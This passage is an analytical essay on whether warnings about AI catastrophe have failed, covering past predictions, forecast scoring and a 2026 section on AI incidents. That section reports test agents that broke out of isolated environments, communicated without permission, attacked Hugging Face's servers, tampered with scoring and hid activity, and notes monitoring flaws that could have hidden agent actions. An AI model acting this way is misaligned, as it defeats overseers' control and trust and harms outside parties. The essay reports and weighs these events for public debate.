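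*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests another way to handle a number that nobody can support. Its example is a six-sided die that has a star on one side and might have one on three others. We could reasonably say that the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. The gap between those figures shows how much of our uncertainty is ignorance, which a single probability would hide. We can treat the mixture the same way by leaving the chance in the species class blank. The total would range from 0.54%, if that chance were zero, to 10.54%, if it were 100%. To rule out the upper part of that range, the skeptic would need evidence about AI's goals and its dependence on people, since the fate of earlier inventions can't do that.

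## The record of warnings about AI systems

People have been warning about thinking machines for more than seventy years, so skeptics can cite those warnings as well as past fears about railways and coffee. On the DealBook panel where Sarah Guo spoke, Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because companies kept releasing new systems and the world didn't end. A poor record of warnings about AI would count for more than a wrong prediction about radio, because it would concern the same technology and often the same people.

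Whether the record is poor depends on the content of each warning. A dated prediction fails if the harm hasn't happened by that date, but a conditional warning stays untested until its condition is met, as with warnings about earlier technologies. A proposed rule can be too strict or come too early, but it isn't a forecast, because its supporters may think the danger is quite unlikely.

### Warnings that skeptics call false

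Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, a reprint from Pessimists Archive, says that the prophecies of Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, "didn’t come true". In a 1949 essay that the *New York Times* didn't print at the time, Wiener wrote that people could be humble and live well with machines, or "be arrogant and die". In 1959 he gave a lecture about the writer Samuel Butler, who had predicted in the 1860s that machines would come to rule people. Wiener said that this catastrophe would come nearer if machines kept working at a higher and higher psychological level. Both warnings were conditional and gave no date, and nobody built machines of that kind in his lifetime.

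Wiener came closer to a dated prediction when he wrote about jobs. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he guessed that automatic machinery would take ten to twenty years to come into wide use, and he expected it to cause worse unemployment than in the 1930s. By 1970 there had been no unemployment on that scale, so skeptics can fairly count this as a failed prediction.

GPT-2 is a weaker example. OpenAI announced this language model in February 2019 but at first released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Newspapers had described the model as too dangerous to release, and people kept repeating the phrase. But OpenAI was taking a precaution against fairly ordinary harms while it looked for evidence, not predicting a catastrophe.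 At most, the precaution turned out to be unnecessary for that model.

Warnings about deepfakes (realistic fake recordings made with AI) were specific about timing, because they concerned the 2024 elections. In July of that year Louis Anslow, who runs Pessimists Archive, wrote that the experts and news outlets who had expected chaos were facing "an awkward anti-climax". The American presidential election was still to come, but he seems to have been right. Someone did use a fake of Joe Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire voters to stay away from a primary, but nobody has shown that deepfakes decided a national election that year. Kapoor and Narayanan studied 78 election deepfakes for the Knight First Amendment Institute and found that about half weren't meant to deceive anyone. Many well-informed people shared an alarm that events did not bear out, though it concerned a lesser harm than technological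 doom.

The two famous statements of 2023 about AI risk contain no dated prediction. In March, the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No laboratory stopped, and no disaster occurred in those six months, but the letter hadn't forecast one. In May, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, without proposing a rule.

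The letter still gives skeptics some support. People who call for a halt presumably think continuing is fairly dangerous, and laboratories have since trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4 without a catastrophe. How much this counts against the signatories depends on how large they thought the danger was, which the letter did not quantify.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who signed the May statement, made a much clearer mistake in 2016, when he said that computers would read scans better than radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026) quotes him explaining that cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on one former student who only interpreted images. The conservative outlet concludes that politicians should be wary of regulating AI on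 the basis of such predictions. The mistake is a reason to distrust Hinton's sense of how fast institutions change, and it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow diffusion. It has less to do with whether a machine could escape control, because the software worked and Hinton was wrong about how many radiologists hospitals would still need.

### A public search for failed predictions

In January 2025 a forum writer who takes the danger of extinction seriously published an investigation into whether AI safety advocates had cried wolf. The writer first checked several published accusations, including an opinion piece in *Forbes*, and found that none cited a specific prediction that had proved false. One accused Hinton of crying wolf, but in 2023 he had expected machines smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so his prediction can't be proved false until 2043. The writer then asked on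 Twitter for examples of failed predictions of AI catastrophe.

None of the responses met the standard. Several people cited GPT-2, and others cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has repeatedly declined to say when he expects disaster.

The most embarrassing replies were about rules. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, had published a report in 2023 that set apart models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP, meaning arithmetic operations, as potentially an existential risk if they were seriously misaligned. It wanted outside audits, strict security and a commitment to withdraw any model that its developer couldn't show to be "absolutely trustworthy". The lower limit was far too low. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at six operations per parameter per word fragment of training text. Meta's Llama 2 had 70 billion parameters and trained on about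 2 trillion fragments:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 8.4 × 10^23

A model that anyone could already download was about eight times over the limit, and it has not threatened anyone's existence. Another reply accused StopAI, a protest group, of claiming that every model above 10^23 risked causing extinction and later deleting the claim, but the writer couldn't confirm this. One commenter thought most such thresholds were meant to trigger measures such as legal liability, not bans.

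The writer acknowledged that fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, that many of them already agreed with the writer, and that the standard for a failed prediction was high. The writer set out to defend the movement and asked many of its supporters for evidence against it, so the search probably missed some. The writer also agreed that if AI capable of disempowering humanity hasn't appeared within ten years at most, skeptics can fairly say that the movement cried wolf.

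The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), a website, has several entries that the search missed. Its makers are anonymous, so the quotations need checking, but many are famous. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence by 1978 at the latest. Both men were looking forward to such machines, and their mistake was optimism. Their predictions support LeCun's complaint that researchers always think success is about ten years away.

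The entry closest to a failed prediction of doom is from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era will be ended" soon after. The archive marks this as falsified in 2023. But in the same essay Vinge said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and that range has not ended. The archive also includes Yudkowsky's 2001 guess that a self-improving AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. He was plainly wrong about the timing of a process on which his later warnings depend, and the forum writer's search should have found this.

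The archive can't show how often AI predictions fail, because it has categories only for falsified and open predictions, and none for those that came true.

### Warnings that cannot fail

Even if safety advocates have made no false predictions, critics can reply that they avoided them by never saying anything definite. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them name an objective measure and a deadline. But in *The problem with P(doom)*, a column about the probability people assign to disaster, the economist Tim Harford (2026) observes that setting a deadline and waiting is not a satisfactory way to test a prediction that everyone will die.

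*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a related charge against Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. By the essay's count, the book's main chapter on why AI would turn out misaligned contains roughly 800 words of dialogue between imaginary aliens and over 1,400 words about an imaginary company, but effectively no experimental results. The essay reasonably asks for signs of the predicted failures in the models we have, not for proof from a hostile superintelligence that already exists.

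Existing forecasts disagree widely. The Irish Times interviewed the philosopher Carissa Véliz for *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). She compares a group of nine forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 with a larger study that put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and concludes that the forecasters are "clueless". The figures cover different events and periods, but that hardly accounts for an eightyfold difference.

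Even a dated forecast is difficult to refute if its probability is low. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Suppose he had said exactly 10%, a skeptic says 0.1%, and 2036 arrives with everyone alive. The skeptic thought this outcome had a probability of 0.999 and Hubinger thought 0.9, so the evidence favours the skeptic by

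0.999 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11

After one failed warning at 10%, someone who had thought the warner and the skeptic equally likely to be right would favour the skeptic by about 53% to 47%. If a person gave ten such warnings about unrelated dangers and none came true, the ratio would be 1.11^10, or about 2.8 to 1. A single failed warning at 80% would count for more, at 5 to 1. So people who sound certain of doom can build up a bad record quite quickly, while people who speak of a 10% chance hardly can, even when they are wrong.

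An essay on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet recommends collecting and scoring all the predictions of a person or movement, instead of denouncing each warning that doesn't come true. It also argues that people should keep warning about serious risks even if each one will probably come to nothing. Both suggestions are sensible, but scoring works only if the warnings include numbers.

Any list of extinction forecasts whose deadlines have passed contains only failures, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. Thomas's argument implies that our survival is still evidence, but the list's 100% failure rate is unimpressive.

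One way round the problem is to forecast smaller losses, because observers can check those forecasts as the years pass. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters of many sizes, starting from a loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Another way is to look for the behaviour that the warnings describe, and there was a good deal of it in 2026.

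### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI published a report on the break-in in August, as did METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in separate closed environments, where each agent was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. The agents found a way to communicate, divided up the work and reached the internet. Some interfered with the scoring or looked for ways to hide part of their activity. About 700 of the more than 1,200 agents involved took part in the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

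Other cases followed. OpenAI agents had used an old wiki to communicate and attacked a public software repository. Anthropic also had loss-of-control incidents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cybersecurity testing.

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, the company says that during the pause it had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood had meanwhile found further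 weaknesses in its internal system, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

The known harm from all this is small compared with the catastrophes people have predicted. Companies had to clean up after break-ins, and there are no reports of deaths.

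### How each side reads the incidents

Many people in AI safety see this episode as a failure of alignment. OpenAI trained the agents to score well, and they pursued the score in ways nobody there wanted. Wiener warned in 1949 that machines would do what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask, which describes the episode fairly well. The same people fear that later agents will do this more skilfully and learn to hide their reasoning.

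Security specialists mostly blame negligence. The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI hadn't properly restricted the agents, which followed a logical path to an outside server, and that commentators panicked because they accepted the industry's story. Poor restrictions explain how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked another company's servers or why some of them interfered with the scoring.

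In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Parmy Olson (2026) also blames OpenAI, which she says had spotted warning signs months earlier and failed to act. She criticises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for writing about the agents as a civilisation with conspirators and comrades. OpenAI explained more plainly that the agents had exploited flaws in the scoring, persisted to an extreme degree with difficult tasks and communicated without permission. Olson is right that none of this requires feelings, but neither does the argument about AI catastrophe, since an agent that persists with the wrong goal can do damage without them.

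In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), the two leading defenders of the adaptation argument, say what they got wrong. They paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, before anyone adopts it. They were also too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. The first mistake reflects the weakness in their argument's opening premise, that large effects come only when people put a technology to use.

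They don't accept that rogue agents are bound to be catastrophic. They think the incidents are mainly a security problem, that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that companies should be liable for what their agents do. They also think the incidents support their view that AI's dangers grow gradually. The behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely. But they write that control isn't a solved problem, and that it will keep pace with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest in it.

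Others fall in between. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* rates a group of recent incidents at Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Prepare ordinary workers for how AI will change their careers* (2026), a guest columnist with a background in software wrote that he still doubts most doom scenarios, because every generation thinks it has invented the technology that will save or destroy humanity. He was disturbed nonetheless, because in his day test environments were isolated and programs did what their programmers designed them to do. The IBM researcher Arthur Samuel relied on much the same assumption in his 1960 reply to Wiener, arguing that nothing comes out of a machine "which has not been put in". Samuel could still correctly say that OpenAI had put in the training that produced the behaviour, but that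 wouldn't reassure Hugging Face.

The record of 2026 is mixed on the features that made earlier technologies manageable. Unlike petrol, these agents looked for ways around restrictions, repeatedly and in large numbers, so they had something like aims, if only for the length of a task. The other features were still present: everyone survived the failures, the agents ran on hardware that OpenAI controlled, and the company could pause training and then resume it. These events don't show whether people could still stop a system that was better at hiding.

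### When the builders give the warning

The most prominent warnings of 2026 came from people who build AI. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and Hubinger's estimate followed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported him. President Trump rejected the idea, arguing that China might overtake the United States.

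Skeptics found the AI companies' warnings suspicious. According to GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t*, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which made it useful to seem all-powerful, and both faced bottlenecks in building data centres, which made a slowdown convenient. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, the freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026) calls the warnings "criti-hype", or advertising disguised as self-criticism, and says that none of them has come to pass. He wrote this for Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns against AI, so some opponents of the technology share the objection. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable, since most of their predictions have been wrong.

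*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in part that the leaders of AI companies were worried before they had anything to sell. Amodei was debating the danger from superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. Musk called AI our biggest existential threat in 2014, and Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

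People without a stake in the companies are worried too. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, wasn't affiliated with a major AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. According to Astral Codex Ten, over half of respondents in a survey of researchers who had presented at AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. That was the highest result, and other wordings of the question lowered the share to about 38%.

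This is a good answer to the claim that the warnings are a fraud, but it doesn't show that they are correct. Someone can be both sincere and self-interested, as Edison was about alternating current. People who dismiss the warnings can also have an interest in doing so. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio and isn't worried, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion. If insiders' predictions are as bad as Ball thinks, LeCun's reassurances deserve less weight too.

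In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026), another skeptic, compares Hubinger's 10% estimate with older forecasts of world war. The American ambassador Joseph Grew thought a future war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world", and in 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving inescapably towards nuclear war. These forecasts are better examples than the usual ones because they came from well-informed people, concerned mass death, and have been wrong so far. But Grew and Morgenthau were nearly certain, while Hubinger gave odds of about nine to one that humanity will be fine.

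In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) rejects the prediction that AI will cause human extinction by 2030, but accepts that AI carries many real risks. He also notes that Coxon, having worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years in all, could know what people there believe but could only guess whether they are right.

### Warnings with dates

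By November, some of the most prominent people in AI safety had begun to name dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects several examples. Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote that it now seemed the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 after all. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity that there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people, or of somebody overthrowing the government. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

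Skeptics have been asking for predictions like these, and they will be able to check some of them soon.

| Who | Forecast | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2026 | A "reasonable chance" of mass death or a coup | May 2027, but he gave no number |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | An intelligence explosion in 2027 | End of 2027 |
| The forum writer, 2025 | AI able to disempower humanity within ten years | 2035 |
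| Hubinger, 2026 | More than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone | 2036, but only weakly |
| Hinton, 2023 | Machines smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | 2043 |

Kokotajlo has taken the largest risk. If 2027 ends without anything resembling an intelligence explosion, skeptics will be able to point to a clear failure of a central claim by one of the best-known people in the field. That failure would count mainly against his timing, just as Yudkowsky's early guess counted mainly against Yudkowsky's. The three who spoke in November are also not independent witnesses, because Christiano and Cotra are married and Mother Jones describes a small world in which many people know each other well.

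They were reacting partly to a METR report of 5 November. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that its AI, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because the models were helping with the work. Anthropic broadly agreed, but it removed the most important data from the published report as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't check the figure. METR takes no money from AI companies but depends on their permission for access. Anthropic offered one of the report's authors a job during the project, and the author turned it down.

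Later that month OpenAI published richer data about its own research. On a similar measure, it found only a small increase in the rate of progress, although many of its employees were using AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. The two companies' results are hard to reconcile while Anthropic keeps its data secret. Recent gains have also depended on huge increases in spending and computing power, which may not continue.
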